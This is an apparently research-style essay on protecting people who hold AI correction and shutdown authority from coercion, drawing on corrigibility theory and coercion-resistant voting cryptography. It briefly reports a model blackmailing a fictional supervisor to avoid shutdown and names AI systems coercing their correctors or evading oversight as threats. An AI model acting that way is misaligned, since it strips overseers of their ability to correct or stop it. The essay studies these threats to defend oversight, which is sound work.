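# Duress signals and coercion-resistant protocols for AI correction and shutdown

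## Correcting an AI, and why the people who can do it may be threatened

Duress signals and coercion-resistant protocols let a threatened person act as they choose while appearing to obey. The simplest version is a second code for a burglar alarm, which seems to switch the alarm off but silently calls for help. Researchers on electronic voting have designed far more elaborate versions for voters under pressure. People who can shut down a powerful AI system may need something similar. Suppose that one official holds the credential, a secret code, for shutting down an AI system that runs a country's electricity grid. A stranger has kidnapped her husband and daughter, and will release them once he is satisfied that she has followed his instructions about the code. He tells her to keep a video call open while she types and to forward any confirmation she receives.

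### Who holds the authority, and who might threaten them

A *correction* is any authorised command that changes, pauses or shuts down an AI system. A *corrector* is a person authorised to issue a correction or help decide on one. The bluntest correction is the kill switch, which *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise et al., 2026) describes as a way for an organisation to quickly shut down a process it believes is contributing to harm.

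The people who can correct or stop an AI system today mostly work for AI companies. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its strongest models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was an export-control measure. No US governance instrument written for AI grants the power to halt a running system. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

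Legislators want to give public officials some of this authority. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the Secretary would verify this through audit, telemetry or on-site inspection. That is a sensible check on companies, but it also creates a record of compliance, and the bill has no provision for a Secretary or an engineer who acts under threat. In California, a panel of experts has recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it still dangerously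 unclear who would trigger a shutdown. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut an escaped system's electricity both quickly and lawfully.

Control over the correctors of an *AI steward* would be especially valuable. An AI steward is a very capable AI to which people have entrusted lasting responsibility for important parts of civilisation. Its correctors might be a council of officials, a court, or several thousand citizens who vote, and they would hold authority over it for decades.

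Following the philosopher Robert Nozick, *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines coercion as narrowing someone's choices by force, or by a threat to make them worse off if they choose outside the permitted set. Threats work only on something the victim values, which is why the stranger took the official's family and left her at her desk. A *coercer* could be a criminal, a political faction, a state, a colleague, or the AI itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. The design of a defence depends most on how much each coercer can see. A kidnapper sees what his victim shows him. A colleague knows the procedures and may be in the room, and a state can keep watching for years. The AI sees everything, because it receives the correction, unless somebody designs the system to prevent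 this.

### What a coercer can demand

The stranger could demand one of three things. He could order the official to issue a correction, such as shutting the system down tonight, perhaps because a blackout would help him. He could order her not to issue any, whatever the system does. Voting researchers call this *forced abstention*, and anyone who benefits from what the AI is doing, including the AI itself, would naturally demand it. Or he could dictate the content of a correction, such as a settings change that exempts his network from the system's monitoring and leaves everything else alone.

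Ordinary stop buttons fail in the first two ways even without a coercer. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button. In the opposite failure, someone presses the button for no reason and injures the riders. The third demand has no equivalent here, because an escalator button carries no content.

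The coercer also has to check something different for each demand. A coercer who demands a shutdown only needs to see the system stop. One who demands abstention has to be sure that no command was sent by any route, which is harder. But the failure to correct the AI is also harder for anyone else to notice, because a corrector who stays silent from fear looks just like one who sees no reason to act. A coercer who dictates the content of a command has to read it or infer it from how the AI behaves afterwards.

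### Theories of correctable AI take the instruction as given

The research field closest to this problem has mostly focused on the AI that receives an order and may resist it, rather than on the people who give the order. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a corrigible AI to meet at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

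Their formal model has three steps. The AI acts, the programmers press the button or do not, and the AI observes the result and acts again. In the model, the chance of a press depends only on the AI's first action, and no one appears except the AI and the programmers. If a kidnapper were coercing the programmers, his influence would simply be part of that probability, and a corrigible AI would shut down for him as readily as for them.

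*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes part of this precise as *shutdown instructability*, which also places conditions on the human. The AI must be obedient, which means that it shuts down with probability 1 if the human requests it. The human must be vigilant, which means that they request shutdown whenever, given the information they have, letting the AI continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. A vigilant human may also request shutdown when there is no need. The AI must also be cautious, so that shutting it down does no harm on average. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI has non-negative expected value for the human if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant.

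They do not include a coercer in their model. The threats that concern them are those an AI might make to escape shutdown, although they note that some users make harmful requests and that designers must limit user control in such cases. Adding a coercer shows where the guarantee fails. If he forces the human to request a shutdown, the AI obeys, since the definition of obedience covers a request whatever its cause. Caution reduces the harm, but only on average across circumstances, and a coercer picks the moment when a shutdown hurts most. If he stops the human from requesting one, the human is no longer vigilant, and the proof of benefit no longer applies even though the AI has done nothing wrong. The model does not cover dictated content, because the instruction is a single choice between stopping and continuing.

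Later work keeps the assumption. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks an AI's objectives so that deference to the human outweighs everything else. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi still has to assume a vigilant overseer. The adversary he considers tampers with the AI rather than threatening the overseer.

One could try to limit the AI's duty to obey to orders given without coercion. Thorstad's version of the problem leaves room for this because he asks for an AI that shuts down on request *in specified circumstances*, though he means circumstances in which the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. I would be wary of this limit, because the AI would then have to judge when its overseers are under duress, and an AI that aimed to keep running could often decide that they are.

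### Watching over the correctors

Security researchers have started to study the human overseers of AI as targets for attack. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, search human oversight for weak points as if it were a computer application. Drawing on earlier work, they hold that effective overseers need an understanding of the system, the power to intervene, fitting intentions, and "self-control", meaning command over their own actions. Bribery undermines an overseer's intentions, while coercion undermines self-control because someone else determines what the overseer does. The attackers they list include criminals seeking a ransom, foreign governments, and AI agents trying to evade oversight.

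Ditz and colleagues' remedy for coercion is training, together with procedures for escalating a coercion attempt and secure channels for reporting it. These help an overseer who receives a threatening letter and has days to respond, but they help much less when the coercer is on the video call. None of the six countermeasures they set out is a signal that an overseer could give while the coercer watches. They also classify coercion as "repudiation", the category for forbidden operations that a system fails to track. Under that classification, the remedy is better records of who did what, but a record that proves to an auditor what the overseer did could also prove it to the coercer.

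The usual alternative is to guard and monitor correctors. This works up to a point, and heads of state live with it, but it is expensive, especially when relatives need protection too. Nine correctors with four close relatives each make 45 people. Guarding one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs of 40 hours, so keeping a single guard beside each person requires 189 guards. Every guard knows where a corrector's family lives, and a coercer can bribe or threaten guards too. Monitoring also intrudes on correctors' privacy well outside working hours, since a monitor looking for signs of coercion has to read their messages and follow their movements at home. A security service that sees every contact a corrector has and every command she enters is also well placed to coerce her itself.

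Anonymity is another possible protection against coercion. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, an undated forum post, proposes splitting an AI's encryption key among secret custodians, who could stop the system if enough of them destroyed their shares. When a commenter objected that someone might threaten the custodians, the author replied that a coercer would first have to know who they were. That is a fair answer as long as their identities stay secret. But anonymity is not available to someone in a public role, such as a cabinet secretary, and it does little against a colleague who may already know who the custodians are.

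### Taking away the coercer's evidence

Another approach limits what the coercer can learn instead of monitoring the corrector. The stranger says he will free the official's family if she obeys and not otherwise. He can hold to that condition only if something he sees, such as the screen, the confirmation message or the AI's later behaviour, differs depending on whether she obeys. If a protocol made obedience and defiance look the same to him, or so similar that he would have to guess, she could appear to follow his orders while acting on her own judgement. A coercer who understood this in advance would have much less reason to take her family. Researchers have pursued this goal for secret ballots since the 1990s. No published protocol appears to apply it to AI shutdown, and it is not obvious that it would work there, because a shutdown may depend on one person and be visible to everyone,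 whereas an election hides each ballot among thousands.

### The cryptographic tools

Voting researchers build such protocols from a few standard parts. The basic one is *public-key encryption*, in which a receiver publishes one key that anybody can use to lock a message and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. In the ElGamal system, common in voting schemes, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Everyone agrees on a number g. The receiver picks a private number x and publishes h = gˣ. To send a message m, the sender picks a fresh random number r and sends the pair (gʳ, m·hʳ). The receiver raises the first part to the power x, which gives hʳ, and divides the second part by hʳ to recover m.

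For example, with the prime 23, g = 2 and x = 6, the public key h is 18. If the official's command has the code 3 and she picks r = 4, she sends (16, 12). The receiver computes 16⁶ = 4 modulo 23, then divides 12 by 4 to recover the code 3. Real primes are hundreds of digits long, which keeps anyone from calculating x from h. But encryption alone does not protect her from the stranger, because if he makes her reveal r, he can undo the encryption and see what she sent.

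A *credential* is a secret that shows a command comes from someone with authority. Voting schemes can attach an encrypted credential to each ballot and check it against an encrypted list of valid credentials without revealing whose it is. For corrections, a component called the *gate* would check credentials, combine the correctors' inputs and pass only valid commands to the AI.

Officials could post encrypted commands on a *public bulletin board*, a record that anyone can read and add to but nobody can alter or erase, so that outsiders can confirm that no command has gone missing. The coercer can read it too, and if he watched an official post her entry, he knows which one is hers. *Mixing* is designed to break that link. A server takes a batch of encrypted entries, shuffles them, and disguises each by multiplying its two parts by gˢ and hˢ for a new random s. With s = 5, the pair (16, 12)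 becomes (6, 13), which looks unrelated but still decrypts to 3. Several independently run servers do this in turn, and the link stays hidden as long as at least one keeps its shuffle secret. Mixing does nothing for a batch of one, which is a problem if a single official holds the authority.

Somebody must eventually decrypt the entries, and anyone who held the key x alone could read every command before the mixing began. *Threshold decryption* divides x among several trustees, say five, so that any three can decrypt an entry together but any two learn nothing. A method by the cryptographer Adi Shamir hides x as the height of a random quadratic curve at zero and gives each trustee a different point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, and therefore x, while two points are consistent with every possible x. To decrypt an entry, the trustees each apply their own share to it and combine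 the results, so they never need to reassemble the key.

Finally, a *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that she knows x, a prover picks a random k and sends a = gᵏ. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, the prover answers with z = k + cx, and the verifier checks that gᶻ = a·hᶜ. Someone who does not know x can prepare for one challenge but will almost certainly face another. The verifier learns nothing about x, since anyone can fabricate a transcript that passes the check by choosing c and z first and calculating a from them. Mixing servers use similar proofs to show that they shuffled honestly without revealing the order, and trustees use them to show that they decrypted correctly. In a common variant, the prover computes the challenge from a formula instead of waiting for a verifier. Such a proof convinces anyone who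 reads it later, so a coercer could demand one from the official as evidence of what she did.

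## What coercion resistance means

The official whose family the stranger kidnapped held the shutdown authority alone. Suppose instead that she sits on a council of nine correctors who vote electronically, and that five votes shut the AI system down. Her protection depends on whether the voting system offers only secrecy of the choice, or also receipt-freeness, or also coercion resistance. Voting researchers defined these properties in that order, as they noticed what a determined coercer could still do.

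### Secrecy and receipts

*Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) defines ballot secrecy to mean that nobody, including the people who run the election, learns how a voter voted. The modern secret ballot dates from 1856, when the Australian colonies introduced identical ballot papers that voters marked in isolated booths. Before that, each party could print its own ballots, and their size and style showed how a person was voting.

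The result can still reveal how people voted. If all nine correctors vote to stop the AI and the council publishes the count, everyone knows each corrector's vote. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson therefore defined privacy relative to the result in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005). An election is private if an observer who cannot interact with the voters can guess a person's vote no better than someone who sees only the tally. By this standard, a system with a single corrector is private, even though anyone who sees the AI stop knows what she decided.

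A simple design gives the council privacy in this sense. Each corrector encrypts her vote, signs it and posts it on the bulletin board, and the servers mix the entries before the trustees decrypt them. Outsiders can see who posted each entry but cannot match names to votes. The official can still prove her vote to the stranger by revealing her random number r. He could also encrypt a vote himself, order her to sign and post it, and look for it on the board.

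In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994), Tuinstra and Benaloh pointed out that all earlier verifiable protocols for secret ballots let voters carry away a receipt that proved how they had voted. This made possible the vote buying and coercion that a polling booth makes impractical. In a *receipt-free* system, a voter cannot prove how she voted even if she wants to, as she might if she is frightened or selling her vote. The property proved hard to achieve. Juels and colleagues recount that other researchers later showed that Tuinstra and Benaloh's own scheme lacked it, and that the cryptographer Tatsuaki Okamoto found the same fault in one of his schemes and had to repair it.

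An ordinary polling station is receipt-free as long as nobody takes a camera into the booth. But a clerk crosses each voter's name off a public list, and a coercer can watch the door, so ballot secrecy does not protect a voter who has been ordered to stay at home.

### Three attacks that receipt-freeness misses

Juels and colleagues describe three attacks on receipt-free voting schemes, one of which is ordering a voter to stay at home. They use *coercion resistance* for the stronger property of leaving no receipt and also withstanding all three attacks.

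In a *randomisation attack*, the coercer orders the voter to submit randomly composed voting material. He does not learn which candidate she voted for, and she may not know either, but her choice now has little effect on the vote she casts. Juels and colleagues give the example of a coercer who favours the Republicans and randomises votes in a heavily Democratic district.

The attack could work against the council if the system shows each corrector the encrypted options "stop" and "continue" in an order only she knows, and publishes whether she picked the first or the second. The coercer orders her to pick the first every time and checks that she did, which turns her vote into a coin toss. Suppose six of the nine correctors would vote to stop the AI, one more than they need. If the coercer randomises three of those six votes, the shutdown passes only if at least two of the three come up "stop",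 which happens half the time.

Nearly all the receipt-free schemes that Juels and colleagues reviewed were vulnerable to *forced abstention*, because they checked each voter's identity publicly to show that only registered people had voted. A coercer could therefore see who had taken part. The one apparent exception checked identities privately, so the public could not confirm that every participant was on the voter roll. Even if the content of a corrector's command stays secret, the attack works against her whenever the gate publishes who has submitted a command or the coercer can see her connect to the gate.

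In a *simulation attack*, the coercer makes the voter hand over her secret keys after registration and then votes in her place. The earlier schemes let him check that the keys were real, for example against a public key, so she could not give him fake ones. A corrector's credential would be more valuable to a coercer than a voter's, because it may stay valid for years instead of one election and its holder can issue corrections at any time. If there were only one corrector, a coercer who obtained the credential could take over that role.

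The proposed remedy is a false credential that the coercer cannot tell from a real one. The person being coerced can hand it over and still use her real credential.

### Defining it with a game

Juels and colleagues define the property precisely with a game. A coin toss decides whether the targeted voter gives the coercer a false key and votes, or gives him her real key and does not vote. The coercer can use the key, post ballots, read the bulletin board and study the result before he guesses how the coin landed. To make the test as hard as possible, he also chooses which vote she casts when she evades him.

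They then compare his success with that of a second coercer in an ideal election, where the keys are useless to him and he sees only the final tally. A scheme is coercion resistant if the difference between the two success rates is *negligible*, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², or 1 over any other power of k as the security parameter k (in practice, the key length) grows.

This comparison leaves out whatever the coercer learns from the tally. That is reasonable for elections with thousands of voters, but for corrections this information may be most of the problem. With only one corrector, a protocol could pass this test even though the coercer learns everything he wants by seeing the AI stop.

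Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, in *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance*, use a definition that counts this information. They assume that the coercer wants full control over the voter's access to the system. An obedient voter follows the *dummy strategy*, relaying messages between the coercer and the system so that he in effect votes through her. A disobedient voter follows a *counter-strategy*, a plan for appearing to obey while pursuing her own aim.

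A protocol is *δ-coercion-resistant* for a given aim if there is a counter-strategy that meets two conditions against every possible coercer:

1. She achieves her aim with overwhelming probability, so that the chance of failure is negligible.
2. P(he concludes that she obeyed, when she obeyed) − P(he concludes that she obeyed, when she used the counter-strategy) ≤ δ, apart from a negligible amount.

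The *distinguishing advantage*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1. It is also the most that a coerced person's defiance can raise the chance that the coercer suspects her. At δ = 0 he learns nothing about whether she obeyed, and at δ = 1 he can tell for certain.

Both conditions are needed because each is easy to meet alone. A person who obeys the coercer gives him nothing to detect but fails the first condition, while a person who openly defies him meets the first but fails the second. The same counter-strategy must also work however the coercer checks, so the coerced person does not need to know in advance what he will look for.

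Küsters and colleagues illustrate the size of δ with a coercer who pays a voter $100 if he believes she obeyed and may harm her if he does not. If δ is 0.8, obeying raises her chance of being paid, and of escaping harm, by up to 80 percentage points, which they note might be a strong incentive to obey.

### A counter-strategy on paper

The voting system ThreeBallot, which Küsters and colleagues analyse, illustrates a counter-strategy. In an election between candidates A and B, each voter fills in three slips. She marks her preferred candidate on two and the other candidate on one, feeds all three into a machine, and takes home a copy of one slip. The machine later publishes every slip in random order.

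Suppose a coercer orders a voter to vote for A and to bring him a copy of a slip with only A marked. If she prefers B, she marks A on that slip and B on her other two slips. She brings him the copy he demanded, and her vote counts for B.

The protection is incomplete because the published slips reveal more than the result does. The coercer can dictate how the voter marks all three slips and then count how many of each kind appear. This helps him somewhat when there are two candidates. When there are ten, a single slip can be marked in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so he can dictate an unusual combination and search for it. Küsters and colleagues find that ThreeBallot offers practically no coercion resistance with that many candidates.

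Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes from their model for a similar reason. A coercer could order a voter to write in a random string of letters as her candidate. If the string appeared in the published tally, he would know she had obeyed, and her vote would be wasted.

Corrections that change a setting are open to the same trick. The stranger could order the official to set a monitoring threshold to 0.73114, then look for that number if the gate published the content of each command. A short menu of permitted settings would make this much harder, but the correctors could no longer make fine adjustments.

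### Why δ is rarely zero

Even a perfect voting system has to announce a result, and the result depends on what the coerced person did. Suppose that the official votes with two other correctors, and that each of them votes to stop the AI with probability one half. The coercer orders her to vote to continue, but she wants to stop it. The council publishes only the number of votes to stop, and these are the chances of each count:

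| | 0 votes to stop | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She obeys | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| She defies | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The coercer's best rule is to suspect her when he sees two or three votes to stop. He then suspects her 75% of the time if she defied him and 25% of the time if she obeyed, so δ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. No cryptography can reduce δ as long as the council publishes the vote count.

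δ falls as the number of voters grows. With eight others who are equally undecided, it is about 0.27, and with a hundred it is about 0.08. But δ also depends on how predictable the others are. If each of the eight would vote to stop only one time in a hundred, a single vote to stop almost certainly came from her, and δ rises to about 0.92. This is a problem for shutdown decisions, because a council would rarely want to stop an AI that seemed to be working well.

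Juels and colleagues make the same point about turnout. If a coercer has ordered one voter to abstain and knows that the other hundred will all vote, he can tell from a total of 101 ballots that she disobeyed. They conclude that coercion resistance in any election depends on the coercer's uncertainty about how other people will behave.

Designers can also use the unavoidable value of δ as a benchmark. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012) show that the Bingo Voting system does as well as an ideal election that reveals only the result, while ThreeBallot does significantly worse even with few candidates. For a council of correctors, this comparison would separate the information that the protocol leaks, which is all that better cryptography can fix, from the information that the decision itself reveals.

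### Deniable encryption, silent alarms and coercion evidence

*Deniable encryption* lets the sender of an encrypted message later produce false random numbers that make the message appear to say something else. It seems like a ready-made solution because, if the stranger demanded the number r that the official used, she could give him a false one consistent with a vote that obeyed him.

Juels and colleagues, citing earlier work, explain why deniable encryption does not solve coercion in voting. It helps when the coercer arrives after the message is sent, but a coercer who arrives earlier can choose the random numbers himself. With the small numbers used earlier to illustrate ElGamal encryption, he could order the voter to send code 3 with r = 4. That encryption always gives the pair (16, 12), so he can compute it in advance and look for it on the board. She cannot lie about the random number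 because he chose it. Deniable encryption also does nothing about forced abstention, because the coercer can still see that she sent a message, even if its content appears harmless.

A silent alarm is meant instead to tell someone else about the threat. A bank teller who presses a hidden button alerts the police, but the robber may still leave with the money. Similarly, an official could alert a security service while the shutdown that the stranger demanded went ahead. A coercion-resistant protocol protects her decision, but possibly without anyone learning that she was under threat. That would be a serious drawback for her husband and daughter, who need someone to find them.

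Other systems aim for *coercion evidence*. They leave coercion possible but produce public evidence of how much took place, so that officials can decide whether to accept the result. An election authority can repeat a vote, but a council that discovered coercion after a shutdown could not undo the hours without power, even if it restarted the AI.

### Disagreement over definitions

Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of coercion resistance. In *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, Smyth (2019) found every definition he examined inadequate. All but one were too weak, because systems that are not coercion resistant could satisfy them, and the remaining one was too strong, because coercion-resistant systems could not satisfy it. In a revised version, Haines and Smyth (2019) accepted one of four definitions but found that applying it takes burdensome combinatorial analysis.

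The disagreement is partly about method. Some definitions use *symbolic* models, which treat the cryptography as unbreakable and study the logic of the messages. In *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*, Küsters and Truderung (2009) considered the existing symbolic definitions complex and rather limited in scope, and proposed one based on what the coercer can know. Other definitions compare a protocol with an ideal one and give a yes-or-no answer. Küsters and colleagues object that such definitions reject many reasonable protocols and do not show how far a protocol falls short. A graded measure seems more useful for corrections, because a small council could never reach δ = 0 and would need to know whether its δ was 0.1 or 0.9.

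Definitions also differ in what they assume about people who are not being coerced. The game devised by Juels and colleagues assumes that each honest voter casts at most one ballot. In *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, Cortier, Gaudry and Yang show that the 2005 protocol can leak information when people change their minds and vote again, because it reveals how many repeat ballots it removed. Suppose that supporters of A never vote twice and supporters of B always do. The number of repeats then equals the number of honest votes for B. If a coerced voter defies her orders and casts one ballot for B, the result shows one more vote for B than there were repeats, so the coercer knows she disobeyed. Cortier and colleagues admit that this pattern is contrived, but any link between how people vote and how often they vote gives the coercer some information. Correctors might well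 revise their commands as an emergency develops, so a definition that ignores repeats would suit them poorly.

A definition written for one protocol can hide that protocol's weaknesses. Loki, a 2024 voting system, came with its own definition of coercion resistance. In *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) tested Loki against the two conditions of Küsters and colleagues and found that it could fail both. In one attack, the coercer casts a ballot for the victim that her evasion strategy cannot override. In another, he can detect that she complied with an order not to vote. Qiao and colleagues trace both weaknesses to assumptions in Loki's definition and to its lack of a full model of when and how often people vote.

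The relationship between coercion resistance and ordinary secrecy is also unclear. Juels and colleagues describe coercion resistance as a strong form of privacy, which suggests that a coercion-resistant system must be private, but Küsters and colleagues show that it isn't always. They imagine an otherwise ideal election in which half the voters announce how they voted. Privacy is poor, but a coerced voter can lie in her announcement and hide among the voters who said nothing.

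They also describe a version of ThreeBallot with ideal privacy and no coercion resistance. Honest voters in this version fill in their slips in only two of the permitted patterns. A coercer can order a voter to use a permitted pattern that nobody else uses, and the published slips will reveal whether she disobeyed. A corrector could face the same problem if her colleagues always submitted commands in one standard form.

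The coercer's assumed power also differs between papers. Juels and colleagues assume that he works remotely and cannot watch the voter continuously. In *VoteXX*, Chaum, Carback and colleagues aim to protect voters against a coercer who learns all their keys, which they call "extreme" coercion resistance. A kidnapper who holds a hostage for several days might well learn all the keys.

A value of δ applies only to the aim the analyst chose. For ThreeBallot, Küsters and colleagues count the voter as successful if she votes for her own candidate whenever the coercer tells her to vote for somebody. If he tells her not to vote, she can stay at home and still meet this aim. They chose it because a coercer can see who enters the polling booth, which made a stronger aim unachievable. An analysis of AI shutdown that used the same aim could give a low δ for a protocol under which a threatened corrector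 can never stop the AI.

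## Whether removing proof of compliance removes the motive to coerce

A coercion-resistant protocol hides whether a threatened person obeyed. Whether it also stops people from threatening her depends on incentives as well as cryptography. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that the mandatory secret ballot does this in elections by denying voters any means of proving how they voted. Voters and the people who might threaten them then know that any punishment would have nothing to do with the actual vote. Juels and colleagues point out that bribery runs into the same problem, because a voter can take the money and then vote as she likes.

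Ballot secrecy has to be mandatory. If voters could choose whether to keep their votes secret, a coercer could order them to show him their ballots and punish anyone who refused.

Schelling also mentions cruder defences against extortion, such as having one's assets legally impounded or breaking the hand one uses to sign cheques. These make obedience impossible, but they would not suit a corrector, who must be able to issue a correction when the AI needs stopping. Secrecy leaves her able to act and removes only her ability to prove what she did.

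### The argument and its inequality

Applied to a corrector, the argument has four steps:

1. A threat gives her a reason to obey only if the chance of punishment depends on what she does.
2. The coercer cannot tell what she did, so he cannot make the punishment depend on it.
3. She knows this, so she acts as she thinks best.
4. The coercer knows it too, so he expects to gain nothing by threatening her.

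If everything holds except the coercer's own understanding, she can still act freely, but he may take her family anyway.

The second step is rarely true without qualification, because δ is rarely zero. Let a be the chance that the coercer punishes her if she obeys, and b the chance if she defies him. Let H be the harm the punishment would do her, and v the value she puts on acting freely, in the same units. Defiance adds (b − a)H to the harm she expects and gains her v, so she does better to obey only if (b − a)H is greater than v. When the coercer decides whether to punish her from what he observes, b − a cannot be larger than δ. The threat can therefore deter her only if

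δH > v.

If v = 10 and δ = 0.01, the punishment must exceed 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000. If the coercer could see exactly what she did, δ would be 1 and any punishment above 10 would be enough. Under the protocol, he must threaten something a hundred times worse, so many ordinary threats, such as a reprimand or the loss of a bonus, would fail.

A kidnapper can easily threaten something a hundred times worse. If the official puts her daughter's life at 1,000,000 on this scale, an extra 1% chance of losing her is an expected loss of 10,000, far more than the 10 she gains by acting freely. She will obey unless δ is below 0.00001, or one in 100,000. If she would accept no added risk to her daughter, δ must be 0 for her to act freely. When a council of nine publishes its vote count, δ cannot get close to either figure. If each of the other eight members is equally likely to vote either way, δ is about 0.27,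 and any punishment above 37 could deter her.

The value of v also depends on the decision. If she believes the AI is about to kill thousands of people, she may defy the kidnapper even at great risk to her family. She has less reason to take that risk over a minor settings change. A coercer can exploit this by demanding something that seems small to her but is valuable to him, such as exempting his network from monitoring.

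The inequality also shows why it is not enough that she *might* have obeyed. Küsters and Truderung acknowledge that their definition has this limit, since it requires only that obedience remain possible from the coercer's point of view. If obedience were possible but unlikely, he could still conclude that she had defied him. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) states that resistance is futile if he can watch her for the whole voting period.

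### Landlords and the secret ballot in Chile

Chile offers some of the best evidence that hiding votes can end a coercer's control over voters. Until 1958 each party issued its own ballot papers, so a farm worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. Many workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on a landlord's estate under long-term arrangements. Most were better off than the migrant labourers outside the estate, and the landlord could expel them. A law of May 1958 introduced a single official ballot listing every party.

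Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, compared the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. They had no record of how individuals voted, so they tested whether the right-wing parties, which landowners traditionally supported, did better where inquilinos made up more of the electorate. In 1957, the right's vote share was 6.1 percentage points higher in municipalities where the inquilino share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher. By 1965 that relationship had disappeared.

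The right lost support across the country in those years, so the comparison between municipalities matters more than the overall fall. In municipalities with more inquilinos than the median, its vote share fell by 30.3 points, compared with 16.2 in the others. Baland and Robinson attribute the 14.1-point difference to the landlords' loss of control. In the province of Colchagua, the right's share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

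This was not a controlled experiment. The 1958 reforms also restricted electoral pacts between parties, and the Christian Democrats, a centrist party, grew quickly in the 1960s. The estimates weaken when Baland and Robinson allow each province to follow its own trend, partly because inquilinos were concentrated in certain provinces. Their results for 1961, the first parliamentary election after the reform, are inconclusive. Even so, support for the right fell most where landlords had the most workers to threaten, which fits the argument well.

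The votes show that workers became freer. Land prices are better evidence of whether landlords also lost interest in controlling them, because a buyer would pay extra for an estate that brought control over its workers' votes. Baland and Robinson estimated that this control made up 25% of the value of land before 1958. Their published abstract, which Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*, reports that the reform lowered prices by about 26% in the areas where such relationships between landlords and workers predominated. Buyers apparently no longer expected to profit from controlling votes, although some may also have feared that newly free voters would elect a government that redistributed land.

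A law that only declares the ballot secret may achieve much less. France held free elections from 1871 but had no effective secret ballot until 1913. Baland and Robinson quote an account of French ballots that differed subtly in thickness, colour and size. Election officials could use these differences to work out how someone had voted and tell local notables, who were often the voter's landlord or employer.

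Even an effective secret ballot protects only the vote. Baland and Robinson note that employers can still threaten dismissal to control what they can see, such as trade union activity and demonstrations. A coercer who could no longer check a corrector's commands might instead try to control her public statements, or order her to stay away from the council.

### Coercers who punish anyway

Some coercers may not care whether they can tell obedience from defiance. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) models a coercer who asks to see the vote, then punishes the voter if it differs from his order or if she does not show it. In a receipt-free system nobody can show him a vote, so he would punish everyone he threatened. In the inequality, a and b would both be 1, and the voter would gain nothing by obeying. A corrector who understood this could act freely, but her family would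 suffer whatever she did.

Schelling asks whether someone who makes a threat must also promise to withhold the harm if the victim complies. The stranger who kidnapped the official's husband and daughter must, because he is offering to release them once he is satisfied. If nothing she does can satisfy him, his promise is worth little. She then has less reason to obey him, but she also loses a way to end the kidnapping, since a receipt would have let her prove that she had obeyed. A protocol that protects the public from a coerced shutdown can therefore leave an obedient victim worse off.

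Deniable disk encryption has a similar problem. One password opens a harmless set of files and another opens the sensitive ones. Specter's *On Deniability and Duress* describes a border guard who demands a journalist's passwords and is prepared to beat her with a rubber hose. With ordinary encryption, a false password fails and the beating goes on, whereas deniable encryption lets her give a false password that appears to work. But a guard who knows how the software works also knows that there may be another password. If she gives him a second one, there could be a third, and if she has told him everything, she cannot prove it.

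Specter warns that merely having unusual software could provoke more violence. He proposes building deniability into every device, so that a journalist's phone looks like anyone else's. A corrector whose role is public cannot blend in, because everybody knows she has a credential.

If a credential holder can hand over fakes, the coercer can keep demanding more credentials and try every one she gives him. He does not need to know which is real, because a command sent with the real one will work. Suppose that each day of violence brings a 10% chance that she gives up the real one. After seven days, the chance that he has it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If she is exhausted and terrified, she may surrender it even though she gains nothing by doing so, since he cannot recognise it and has no reason to stop. The motive argument concerns threats, which work by changing what someone chooses to do.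 It applies less well to violence that leaves her unable to make a considered choice.

No protocol can guarantee that a coercer will stop, but a good one can limit what he gains by continuing. If each credential expired after two days unless its holder renewed it in person, the chance in this example would fall to 19%. Requiring more than one credential to stop the AI would reduce his gain further. Neither measure would help against a coercer who wants her to do nothing, because he can achieve that by holding her until the time to decide has passed.

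### Correctors who doubt the secrecy

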